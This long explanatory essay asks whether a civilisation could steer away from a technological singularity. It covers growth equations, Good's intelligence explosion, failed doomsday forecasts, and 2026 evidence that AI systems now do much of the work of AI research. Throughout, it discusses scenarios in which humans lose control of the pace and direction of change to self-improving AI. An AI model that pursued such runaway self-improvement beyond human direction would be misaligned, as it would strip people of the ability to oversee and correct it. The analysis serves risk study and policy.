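# Whether a civilisation can steer its growth away from a technological singularity, and who would do the steering

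## What it would mean to steer away from a singularity

A technological singularity is a point at which growth in intelligence or technical power becomes too fast for people to follow or direct. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam used the word in roughly this sense in 1958, when he recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating technical change that seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that this could happen through machines designing better machines. Many people credit the idea in its present form to Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction author who wrote about it in 1993. Ray Kurzweil later popularised the idea and predicted a singularity in 2045, as a short history of the term in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) recounts.

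Steering is deliberate action that changes the speed, ceiling or direction of growth. Whether a civilisation could steer away from a singularity depends first on which meaning of the word is intended. Writers have used it for a date at which a growth equation gives an infinite value, for the runaway growth in machine intelligence that Good described, and for a point beyond which people cannot predict the future. These need not occur together. A growth equation can go to infinity even if it doesn't include intelligent machines, and machines could become too advanced for people to understand without anything becoming infinite.

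### Growth that reaches infinity

Take any quantity that describes the size or power of a civilisation, such as its population, its energy use or its stock of technical knowledge. The path of that quantity over time is its growth trajectory. One equation covers a wide range of trajectories:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = a\,x^{\beta}$$

Here $x$ is the quantity, $t$ is time, and $dx/dt$ is the growth rate of $x$. The positive constant $a$ sets the general pace. The exponent $\beta$ measures feedback, or how strongly the existing amount of $x$ speeds up further growth. If $x$ doubles, the growth rate is multiplied by $2^{\beta}$.

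With $\beta = 1$, a quantity twice as large grows twice as fast. The result is exponential growth, like money at a fixed rate of interest, and every doubling takes the same time, $(\ln 2)/a$. With $\beta$ below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before, though the quantity still eventually exceeds any given value. With $\beta$ above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the times shrink fast enough that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period.

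To find the date at which that happens, put everything containing $x$ on one side of the equation and integrate from the starting value $x_0$ at time 0:

$$\frac{x_0^{\,1-\beta} - x^{\,1-\beta}}{\beta - 1} = a\,t$$

When $\beta$ is above 1, the exponent $1-\beta$ is negative, so the term $x^{1-\beta}$ shrinks towards zero as $x$ grows without bound. The left side therefore never exceeds a fixed number, and $x$ becomes infinite at

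$$t^{*} = \frac{1}{a\,(\beta - 1)\,x_0^{\,\beta-1}}$$

This is a finite-time singularity. It comes sooner if $a$ or the starting quantity $x_0$ is larger. A larger $\beta$ also brings it closer if $x_0$ is at least 1 in the chosen units.

When $\beta = 2$, the solution is $x = x_0/(1 - t/t^{*})$, and $x$ doubles each time half the remaining time to $t^{*}$ passes. If the first doubling takes 10 years, the next takes 5, the next 2.5, then 1.25, and the infinite series adds up to 20 years. After ten doublings, $x$ is 1,024 times its starting size and about a week remains, and after twenty, ten minutes remain. The table compares this case with two weaker kinds of feedback. All three start at size 1 and double in the first ten years.

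| $\beta$ | Successive doubling times (years) | Size after 19 years | Size after 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 14.1, 20, 28.3 | 3.2 | 7.1 |
| 1 | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 2 | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 | 20 | none: infinite at year 20 |

Feedback only slightly above the threshold also leads to a singularity, but with $\beta = 1.1$ and the same first doubling time, it is about 149 years away.

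No population, power supply or computer can become infinite, and no factory doubles in ten minutes, so some other rule must replace the equation by the date $t^{*}$ at the latest. The equation doesn't specify what that rule would be. Growth might flatten because something ran out, or because people held it back. It might also continue at a tremendous but finite speed under new conditions, which is the possibility that worries people.

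Much of the talk about singularities concerns plain exponential growth, which never becomes infinite at a finite date. Walsh contrasts $1/(1-t)$, which goes to infinity at $t = 1$, with $2^t$, which has a finite value and slope at every moment. He also objects that exponential growth in intelligence depends on the measuring scale, since it is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A finite-time singularity remains on a logarithmic scale, but some other changes of scale remove it. If the quantity in the worked example is scored as $1 - x_0/x$, the score rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 over the 20 years. This hardly matters for people or watts, which are natural units. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so a claim that it will "go to infinity" by some date means little until someone specifies what they are counting.

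Exponential growth also has a common imitator, the S-shaped curve. In its simplest version, the logistic equation, growth starts out exponential and then slows as the quantity nears a ceiling $K$:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = r\,x\left(1 - \frac{x}{K}\right)$$

An S-curve grows fastest at half its ceiling and slows after that. If the ceiling is 1,000 times the starting size, the S-curve is at 31 when a true exponential has doubled five times and reached 32. When the exponential reaches 1,024, the S-curve is at about 506. Five doublings later, the exponential has passed 32,000 and the S-curve has reached only 970. Early measurements can't be used to tell the two curves apart unless they are very precise.

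### Good's intelligence explosion

Good's argument is about a cause, and it contains no equation. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, quotes the central passage, which breaks into four steps:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
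4. The better machines could design better ones again, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in machine intelligence that occurs because each generation of machines designs a better one. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. No one did, but his argument does not depend on when the machine is built.

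The first three steps are nearly true by definition. Good included machine design in the meaning of "ultraintelligent", so anyone who accepts that such a machine could exist has already accepted that it can design machines better than its makers can. The argument depends mainly on the fourth step, which does not specify how much "better" each generation is. If every generation improves on the last by the same fraction and takes the same time to do it, growth is exponential. If the generations also get quicker, there may be a finite-time singularity. But Walsh points out that if each improvement is half the size of the previous one, a machine can keep improving itself forever without exceeding twice its original intelligence. Good therefore gave a reason to expect feedback, but not any particular value of $\beta$ in the growth equation.

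Another of Walsh's objections, which he counts among the strongest, is that being good at a task differs from being good at improving one's ability to do it. People find it far easier to learn a skill than to learn how to learn. In 2016 he pointed out that deep learning, despite its successes in speech and vision, had not improved itself; people had worked out every improvement to the algorithms. This only partly answers Good, who defines his machine as a superb designer of machines. It is a stronger objection to the assumption that ordinary progress in AI leads smoothly to such a machine. The observation about deep learning is also out of date, since AI systems now do a good part of the work of improving AI systems.

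### Vinge's horizon and what lies past it

Vinge asked what Good's intelligence explosion would look like to people living through it. He defined the singularity as the point when people's existing models of the world stop working and "a new reality rules". He argued by analogy with animals, which adapt mostly through natural selection, a process of trial and error in the world. Humans can run trials in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such trials much faster still would be to people roughly what people are to animals, and people could no more predict what those minds would do than an animal could predict a city. Vinge thought science-fiction writers had noticed this first, because their careful extrapolations now ran into "an opaque wall across the future" only a few decades ahead. He said he would be surprised if the singularity came before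 2005 or after 2030.

In this sense, a singularity is a limit on what a particular observer can predict. It does not require infinite growth, since growth could level off beyond the point the observer can foresee. It still matters for steering, because steering requires foreseeing, at least roughly, what a policy will do. If nobody can tell which policy leads to which outcome, people may keep the formal power to choose after it has stopped being useful.

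Vinge named the time after the singularity the Posthuman era. A narrower term, the post-singularity regime, is more useful for judging whether a civilisation has avoided a singularity. It means the condition after such growth in which human beings no longer set the pace or direction of change. Life in such a regime could be good or bad. Vinge thought human extinction possible, but he also described the kindest version he could imagine, in which people who chose to remain unaltered might keep "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves". Both outcomes count as post-singularity regimes because human beings don't decide what happens next in either. For someone who thinks the kind version is worth having, the question is which regime to steer towards.

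### Ways of steering, and slowdowns that nobody chose

Deliberate action on a growth trajectory can take four forms, and the growth equation helps to show how they differ.

Slowing means lowering the pace, $a$, while leaving the feedback unchanged. In the example with $\beta = 2$, halving $a$ at the outset moves the singularity from year 20 to year 40, but halving it in year 19 moves the singularity only to year 21. Slowing postpones a finite-time singularity but cannot by itself remove one, so its value depends on what people do with the extra time. Pacing, the 2026 term for deliberately slowing the most advanced AI development without ending it, is a form of slowing. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress" and argued that even an extra year or two, spent on making AI systems do what their developers intend,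 could greatly reduce the danger (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

Capping sets a ceiling on $x$ and allows growth up to it. One example is a ban on training AI models with more than a fixed amount of compute, the computing power used to develop, train and run them. If the cap holds, $x$ follows an S-curve because people chose to limit it. The cap has to hold for as long as the danger lasts, which may be indefinitely.

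Redirecting growth changes what grows or what the growth is used for. A society that used AI to design medicines but not to design AI would still see rapid change, but it would weaken the feedback and so lower $\beta$. Lowering $\beta$ to 1 or below removes the finite-time singularity, which no amount of slowing can do. Vinge wanted a different redirection, with more work on tools that amplify human intelligence, such as teams of people and computers, so that humans might take part in whatever came. He admitted that he could not say this would be safer. Though he held that competition would defeat any attempt at prevention, he thought people could still set the initial conditions, when a small push could change the outcome.

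Stopping means holding the chosen quantity at its present level. It is the simplest of the four to describe, and it requires those who would have gained from further growth to give up the most.

Growth can also slow without anyone steering it, when it meets a physical or economic limit. Vinge described one such limit when he imagined how the singularity might fail to arrive. Computer hardware would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work that further improvement required. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* lists more recent candidates. Returns from making AI models larger may diminish, or chip factories and electricity grids may be unable to expand fast enough. The company considers a stall unlikely because no capability it can measure has yet begun to level off. That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because an S-curve can look like an exponential for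 a long time before it flattens.

Restraint is a decision not to develop or use a technology that is attainable and would bring an advantage. A country that goes without a weapon it could not have built has shown no restraint, nor has a company that drops a product nobody wanted. Growth has met a limit if it would have stopped even had everyone involved wanted it to continue. Steering includes restraint, but also what one party does to another. When a government denies advanced chips to a rival, the rival's progress slows because of the government's decision, so the rival has neither met a limit nor restrained itself.

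Growth can level off because a civilisation hits a limit or because it restrains itself, and the two can look identical on a graph. A limit binds everyone without agreement or inspectors, though a new invention may one day get round it. Restraint lasts only while those who could break it choose not to, or while someone can prevent them. If a civilisation stopped growing because it ran out of energy, that would therefore not be evidence that it could have stopped on purpose. Technological determinists think that what gets invented, and roughly when, does not depend on what people choose, so they expect apparent cases of restraint to turn out to be limits or short delays.

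### Recursive self-improvement

The feedback that Good imagined now exists in part. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems, in a repeating cycle. Writers disagree about how complete the cycle must be to count. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and by that standard reported in 2026 that "we are not there yet". Amodei, writing in September of that year, used it for AI's growing part in building the next generation, and by that standard found it starting to happen across the industry. The two statements are compatible, and they show a difference from Good's scenario, which began with a machine already superior to people at everything. The current cycle began with machines that were worse than people at most of the work and took it over piece by piece, so there may be no single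 day on which the cycle becomes fully autonomous.

By late 2026 AI systems did much of the work of AI research, but people still directed it. In August Anthropic's model Claude "led" about 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026). Claude was counted as leading a task when it did most of the work from a general instruction while people supervised. It did none of the measured work with full autonomy, and a Claude model assigned the ratings. In September OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided but failed 75% of complex programming tasks on the software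 that runs trained models, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports an outside assessment which estimated that Anthropic's improvement on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as before.

The work people have kept is mostly choosing problems and judging results. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, thinks the cycle will stall here. He points to an experiment in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished conference papers and had the human authors grade the results. The agents could build and run experiments, but they did not recognise when an approach had failed and they needed to start again. Anthropic replies to this kind of objection that most progress in AI is incremental, so research would still compound if everything except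 judgement were automated. It adds that judgement may be one more skill that models lack for a while and then acquire. Anthropic reports that, in a set of research sessions that had gone astray, Claude's suggested next step beat the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Anthropic had picked moments where the human had chosen badly, so these figures do not show that Claude's judgement is better than a researcher's, but the rise suggests that it is improving. If people also hand over choosing problems and judging results, they give up the part of the cycle where they can most easily slow it.

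### The questions in order

Judging whether a civilisation can avoid the post-singularity regime involves six questions, and an answer to an early one can make the later ones unnecessary.

1. Where is growth heading, and how far ahead can anyone know? If feedback is weak, or the danger centuries off, there is little to steer away from yet.
2. Will growth restrain itself? A limit that arrives in time would do the work without anyone's agreement.
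3. If it will not, does competition defeat deliberate restraint? Those who would gain by holding back together may each gain more by pressing on alone.
4. What has happened when people tried to hold back other technologies? A theory on which restraint is impossible has to explain any case where it lasted.
5. Which part of the growth could people hold back, and how much time would that buy?
6. Who could do it: the companies that build the most capable AI models, national governments, states bound by treaty, a world authority, or a machine to which people had given the task? The last of these might prevent an intelligence explosion and still leave human beings in a post-singularity regime.

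## Judging where growth is heading, and how far ahead anyone can see

The date of one forecast finite-time singularity has already passed. In November 1960, *Science* published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", by Heinz von Foerster, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of systems that regulate themselves), and his University of Illinois colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. The paper fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population estimates, and the curve reached infinity on that Friday. When the day came, the world had about 8.3 billion people.

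Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows a population down, because animals compete for food and space. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot suggested that people might be an exception. People can communicate and join forces against nature, so a larger population might be better at keeping its members alive. They therefore let growth per person rise with the size of the population, $N$:

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = a_0\,N^{1+1/k}$$

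This is the growth equation with $\beta = 1 + 1/k$. The three authors looked for the constants that best matched 24 published estimates, from the time of Christ to 1958. They got $k = 0.99$, so $\beta$ was about 2.01, almost exactly the case in which each doubling takes half the time that remains. With $t$ as the calendar year, their fitted formula was

$$N = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}$$

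The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%, and the paper gave the date a margin of error of five and a half years either way. According to the paper, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years from the evidence of his time, and Napoleon to within 30.

The table sets the formula's values beside United Nations estimates, in billions of people.

| Year | Formula | Actual population |
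|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

For three decades the formula's population estimates were, if anything, too low. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby titled a note in *Science* "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway between the article and its predicted doomsday. By 2000 the formula's estimate was about 12% too high, and by 2020 it was more than three times the actual population.

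Anyone watching the growth rate could have seen the failure coming much earlier. The formula requires population to grow each year by 0.99 divided by the number of years left, which is 1.5% in 1960, 2.1% in 1980 and 14% in 2020. The actual rate peaked a little above 2% in the 1960s and then fell, mostly because people had fewer children. It dropped below the formula's rate in the mid-1970s, some twenty years before the population dropped below the curve. A total includes past growth, so it is slow to show a change of course.

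The margin of five and a half years was also misleading, because it assumed that the equation was right. Even with an equation of the same form, the date was less certain than the margin suggested. With the interactive version in *End of the world in 2026?*, a reader can move doomsday to about 2100, raise $k$ to 1.17 and still get a reasonable fit.

Von Foerster and his colleagues proposed a "peoplo-stat", a regulator that would hold population constant as a thermostat holds a temperature. They thought finding a way to hold the population steady mattered more than which level people chose. Since nobody wanted shorter lives, the regulator would have to cut the birth rate by about half, to slightly more than two children per family. The means they mentioned included legislation and heavy taxes on larger families. The world's birth rate has since fallen by about half without a world regulator,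 so their estimate of the change required was much better than their doomsday forecast.

### Fitting the whole of economic history

Sixty years later David Roodman, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, tried something similar with the size of the world economy. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) he used estimates of total world output going back to 10,000 BCE. His model was stochastic, meaning that chance is part of the process, whereas a smooth curve like von Foerster's treats every plague and boom as an error in the data. At each moment output grows by an amount that depends on its present size, plus a random shock. Roodman searched for the constants, including the strength of the feedback, that made the recorded history most probable, and then ran the model forward many times with different shocks.

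Nearly every run of Roodman's model ended with infinite output, and the median date was 2047. Roodman did not offer this as a prediction, since he knew the model had to fail before output became infinite. Figures for the ancient economy are rough guesses, and growth in recent decades had been slower than the fitted model led him to expect. He also explored a version with natural resources, in which growth could end in collapse as well as explosion. He concluded only that the steady growth of the last two centuries may be less stable than it looks.

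The slow recent growth is the most serious of these problems. World population's growth rate also fell below its curve while the long-run fit still looked excellent. The economic curve hasn't necessarily failed, because a new source of feedback, most obviously AI, could bring growth back to it. But the evidence for that would have to come from AI, because the previous twelve thousand years show little more than that growth has sped up before.

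### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the claim that there will be an intelligence explosion. He grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may reach human intelligence and that "general intelligence" is a meaningful quantity, but he objects to the growth the hypothesis assumes. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times its starting level at 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks that a claim like this starts out improbable and needs correspondingly strong evidence, and that its defenders have not supplied it.

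Thorstad gives four further reasons for doubt. One is that good ideas become harder to find once the easy ones are gone. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in chipmaking fell eighteenfold, and the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling only because companies put in far more money and labour. He thinks replacing human researchers with machines would not remove the difficulty, because it lies in the problem itself.

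Bottlenecks are another reason. If nine-tenths of a program's running time were eliminated and the last tenth could not change, the program would run only ten times faster. Chips also face physical limits, since they overheat and their transistors are already only about ten times the width of an atom. Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence rises more slowly than the things engineers know how to increase. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in compute brought roughly steady gains in performance. The best circuits held about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say that computers had become that much more intelligent.

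These reasons can be put into the growth equation. Let $x$ be the level of AI capability. Suppose that better AI raises the amount of effective research in proportion to $x^{m}$, and that each proportional gain gets harder as $x^{b}$. Then

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = a\,x^{\,1 + m - b}$$

If $m$ is larger than $b$, $\beta$ is above 1 and growth explodes. If $b is larger, growth slows even if AI does all the research. Thorstad's evidence about drugs and chips supports a substantial $b$, and bottlenecks limit $m$. But we can't tell from either which is larger for AI research, and most of that evidence comes from fields where people did the research and the products did not help much with further research.

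Thorstad's most durable point is that fast growth over a short period does not show that growth will be sustained. The philosopher David Chalmers had argued that small differences in ability lead to large differences in what people can design. His example was Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer when an average person would have invented nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the very beginning of a field, when there were still easy discoveries to make. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion has to show that fast growth would continue while intelligence rose a hundredfold or a thousandfold. Thorstad uses the population forecast of 1960 as an example of how inferring sustained growth from local growth can fail.

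### What changed in 2026

Thorstad wrote before anyone had much direct evidence about AI speeding up AI research. That evidence now exists, though companies have released only part of it. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published some of it in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), which gives the pretraining loss of the company's models going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each word or fragment that actually came next in a text it had not seen. A model that always gave the right answer a probability of one half would score 0.69, and a perfect predictor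 would score zero.

METR, an organisation that evaluates the abilities and risks of AI models, fitted two straight lines to the loss figures for 13 models, all scored on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. This means that the typical probability a new model gave to the correct next fragment of code rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it. METR has since put the ratio between the two rates of loss reduction at four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

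The ratio of seven reflects both fast recent progress and slow progress before it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. The company's progress in those years came mostly from later stages of training. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous writer gw suggests that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, solved the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated human research at once. If so, the steep line shows OpenAI catching up, and it should flatten again when the backlog is gone. The code sample was also small, and Mowshowitz mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of measurement. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss, which had not stalled before 2026,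 also seems to have fallen faster that year, but less clearly. That fits the idea that part of OpenAI's jump was a recovery.

Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they scored 127 and 149 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of capability that the research group Epoch AI calculates by combining many tests. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 a year for models without the newer training in step-by-step reasoning. The index has no matching bend in early 2026. METR's staff suggest that models differ in how well they use long written reasoning, a skill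 that raises scores on the index but that pretraining loss doesn't measure.

The capability index bends in 2024 and OpenAI's loss bends in 2026. In a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist adds a third bend by separating the companies. On this breakdown, the 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's, and Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. Each company's pace therefore doubled once, with roughly steady progress before and after. AI agents doing research could not have caused the first acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were too weak, and nostalgebraist asks why the second should have a different cause. Anthropic might just have made the same improvement in training later. If the feedback were compounding, one would expect the same company to speed up repeatedly, and the published measures don't yet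 show that.

The best evidence on the other side comes from METR's investigation inside Anthropic. The investigators found that the company's progress between October 2025 and October 2026 was about twice as fast as in the year before. They thought AI was probably responsible for most of the extra speed that remained at the end of the period. The published report omits most of the evidence they found most informative (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*), so outsiders can't check the claim that would answer nostalgebraist.

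Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, calculated how much AI would have to help researchers to produce a doubling:

1. Capability grows through better algorithms and through more compute for training. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to increase four to nine times.
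3. Faster discovery uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement further, to perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about twelve times, close to Cotra's figure. People are bad at judging how much a tool has helped them, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. But the calculation shows that Thorstad's diminishing returns and rapid acceleration can both be real, because AI can add labour faster than ideas get harder to find.

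In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) separates two conclusions that people had tended to treat as one. He takes the report as strong evidence that AI will soon be able to do all of AI research, but as only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. A modest rise in capability had added much more research labour than he expected, and the pace had doubled without a matching increase in compute. That rules out the view that a shortage of compute would cancel the benefit of extra labour from the start, but compute could still become a bottleneck later. In the equation, $m$ has turned out larger than Davidson thought, and he says that whether it will stay larger than $b$ "could go either way".

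Some algorithms bring little benefit in small experiments but a large one in big training runs, which might also slow a software intelligence explosion. Without more compute, researchers could not discover or use such algorithms well. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, concludes that they do, though probably not by much. His answer depends on how companies measure their algorithmic progress, which he had to guess.

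All this weakens Thorstad's case in one respect. In 2024 he could fairly say that believers in an explosion had offered little besides thought experiments and trends they had read too much into. By late 2026 AI was doing much of the work in the loop, and outside investigators with access to a company's records thought it had sped the company up. The claim of a fast period of self-improvement no longer looks extraordinary. His demand for evidence of sustained growth still stands. A year of faster progress at one company, or nine months of a steeper trend at another, is the kind of local evidence he warned about, and even two thousand years of accelerating population growth did not show that the acceleration would last.

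Thorstad's conclusion is also only partly reassuring for a steerer, because people might lose control of the pace and direction of change well before mach­ines reach the level he considers. He argues against expecting growth to carry machines hundreds or thousands of times beyond human intelligence. Davidson expects that automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast, even if it never accelerated further, and he thinks society could not cope with that. A civilisation might therefore enter a post-singularity regime even if $\beta$ in the growth equation stayed below 1 throughout.

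### How far apart the forecasters are

People who have studied the same evidence disagree about the date by decades. At the early end, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They mean AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028. Cotra finds that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

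After reading METR's report, Lifland and his colleagues moved their forecast dates earlier. Less than three months before, their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress as much as they now believe it has. They are unusually open about their errors, and they admit that they could not settle on an explanation for what their model got wrong. Still, a forecast that moves this far on a single report may well move again on the next one.

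Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks forecasts of this kind rely on tests that don't resemble real work closely enough. One popular measure is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that AI can complete. Naam compared task lengths extrapolated from test scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. For an 80% success rate, the extrapolated tasks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's, and he finds that the gap has been widening. A factor of 33 is only about five doublings, so if real work followed the tests with a fixed delay, the forecasts would be about five doubling times too early. A widening gap is a more serious problem, because then the forecasters have the speed wrong as well.

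Surveys of AI researchers have given later dates, and the answers depend heavily on the question. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers when machines would be able to outperform people at every task. The combined forecast gave even odds by 2047, thirteen years earlier than the forecast from a survey one year before. When the question was about automating every occupation, the even-odds date was 2116. The two achievements are nearly the same, so the gap of almost seventy years shows that many respondents had no settled forecast.

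Planning around any one of these dates would be a mistake. Serious forecasters put substantial probability on the next two years, and nobody has evidence that would rule out either an early date or a late one. A plan for steering growth has to work tolerably well in both cases.

### What cannot be known in advance

Better data would narrow the spread, but some philosophers and social scientists have argued that other obstacles to forecasting would remain no matter how good the data became.

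Karl Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) gives the best-known argument that nobody can predict the course of history, at least where it depends on new knowledge. Popper argued that history depends heavily on the growth of knowledge, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know, because anyone who could state a future discovery today would already have made it. He applied this to calculating machines as well as people, so someone trying to steer growth could not get around the problem by asking an AI system what it would discover next year.

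The pace of discovery can be predictable even when its content isn't. For decades, engineers forecast the number of transistors on a chip without knowing which inventions would make their forecasts come true. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that developers use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Popper did not deny that conditional social forecasts are possible, and would not have objected to this one.

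The reply is incomplete, because anyone steering growth also needs to know what machines will be able to do. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who said of the OpenAI figures that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. A forecaster might know almost exactly how well next year's model will predict code but have little idea whether it can design a virus or run a laboratory. Under Popper's argument, then, the speed of growth can still be forecast, but its consequences, which are the reason for steering, are much harder to foresee.

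David Collingridge explained what this means for control in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its effects to see what needs changing. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and change is slow and expensive. His example was the car. In the early twentieth century, a British Royal Commission judged that the worst danger of cars was the dust they threw up from unsurfaced roads. Nobody could have blamed the commission for failing to foresee suburbs, smog and oil wars, but by the time those problems were obvious, whole cities depended on cars.

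Since people will often be wrong about a young technology, Collingridge advised them to choose options that they can correct later. They should look for signs of error, keep alternatives available, and avoid depending on anything that would be slow to replace. This is good advice for cars and power stations, but it has two weaknesses when applied to an intelligence explosion. First, correction takes time, and if growth is fast, the period between seeing the harm and losing the ability to act may be too short. Second, correction requires people who still have the power to make it. A post-singularity regime by definition removes that power, so people would have to avoid entering one in the first place.

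The remaining obstacle is that people respond to forecasts. If enough customers believe a healthy bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. This standard example of a self-fulfilling prophecy appears in Petr Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). A forecast of imminent superhuman AI could work in the same way, by attracting money and persuading governments that they must race. It could also make itself false by frightening people into stopping. Lifland and his colleagues seem to hope for this, since they also call for an industry-wide pause in the post announcing their forecast for 2027.

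Jedlička thinks that forecasters of AI risk neglect such responses. He examines two recent scenarios in which humans gradually lose influence as institutions hand over their work to AI. Both include feedback that worsens the damage but none that resists it. People in these scenarios watch society slide towards disaster and never seriously organise against it, which he finds implausible. He proposes the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of a technological singularity. It might involve mass movements, counter-movements or countries splitting into those that adopt AI and those that refuse it. On this view, the most serious disruption could come before a technological singularity, and perhaps even if one never happens. He does not show that it will, since his historical cases are analogies and he offers no way of estimating when such a break would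 occur.

A forecaster can try to allow for the audience's reaction. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a public forecast can still be correct under certain conditions. Suppose a forecaster announces a probability $p$ that people will lose control of AI within ten years, and the announcement leads to precautions that change the true probability to $0.6 - 0.5p$. Announcing 60% would be wrong, because the precautions would reduce the risk to 30%, but announcing 40% would be right, because the risk after precautions would also be 40%. A forecast that stays correct after people react always exists if a slightly different announcement produces only a slightly different response.

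A public forecast that stays accurate after people react to it may not exist if the reaction jumps. Suppose governments ignore any announced risk below 30%, leaving the true risk at 60%, but ban the technology at 30% or above, cutting the true risk to 10%. Every possible announcement is then false. Jedlička's social singularity is a jump of this sort, so Grunberg and Modigliani's result doesn't help there. Forecasters can still make conditional statements, such as what they expect if nobody slows development, and these are the most useful kind for someone deciding whether to slow it. But if governments act, that condition no longer holds, and if no explosion comes, nobody can easily tell whether they prevented one or there was nothing to prevent. This makes the historical record a biased guide.

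### Deciding without a date

Those steering growth can make many of their decisions without predicting when a singularity would come. A government or company can choose which signs of danger to watch, who will check them, and what action will follow, just as a fire brigade can place alarms and plan its response without knowing when the next fire will start.

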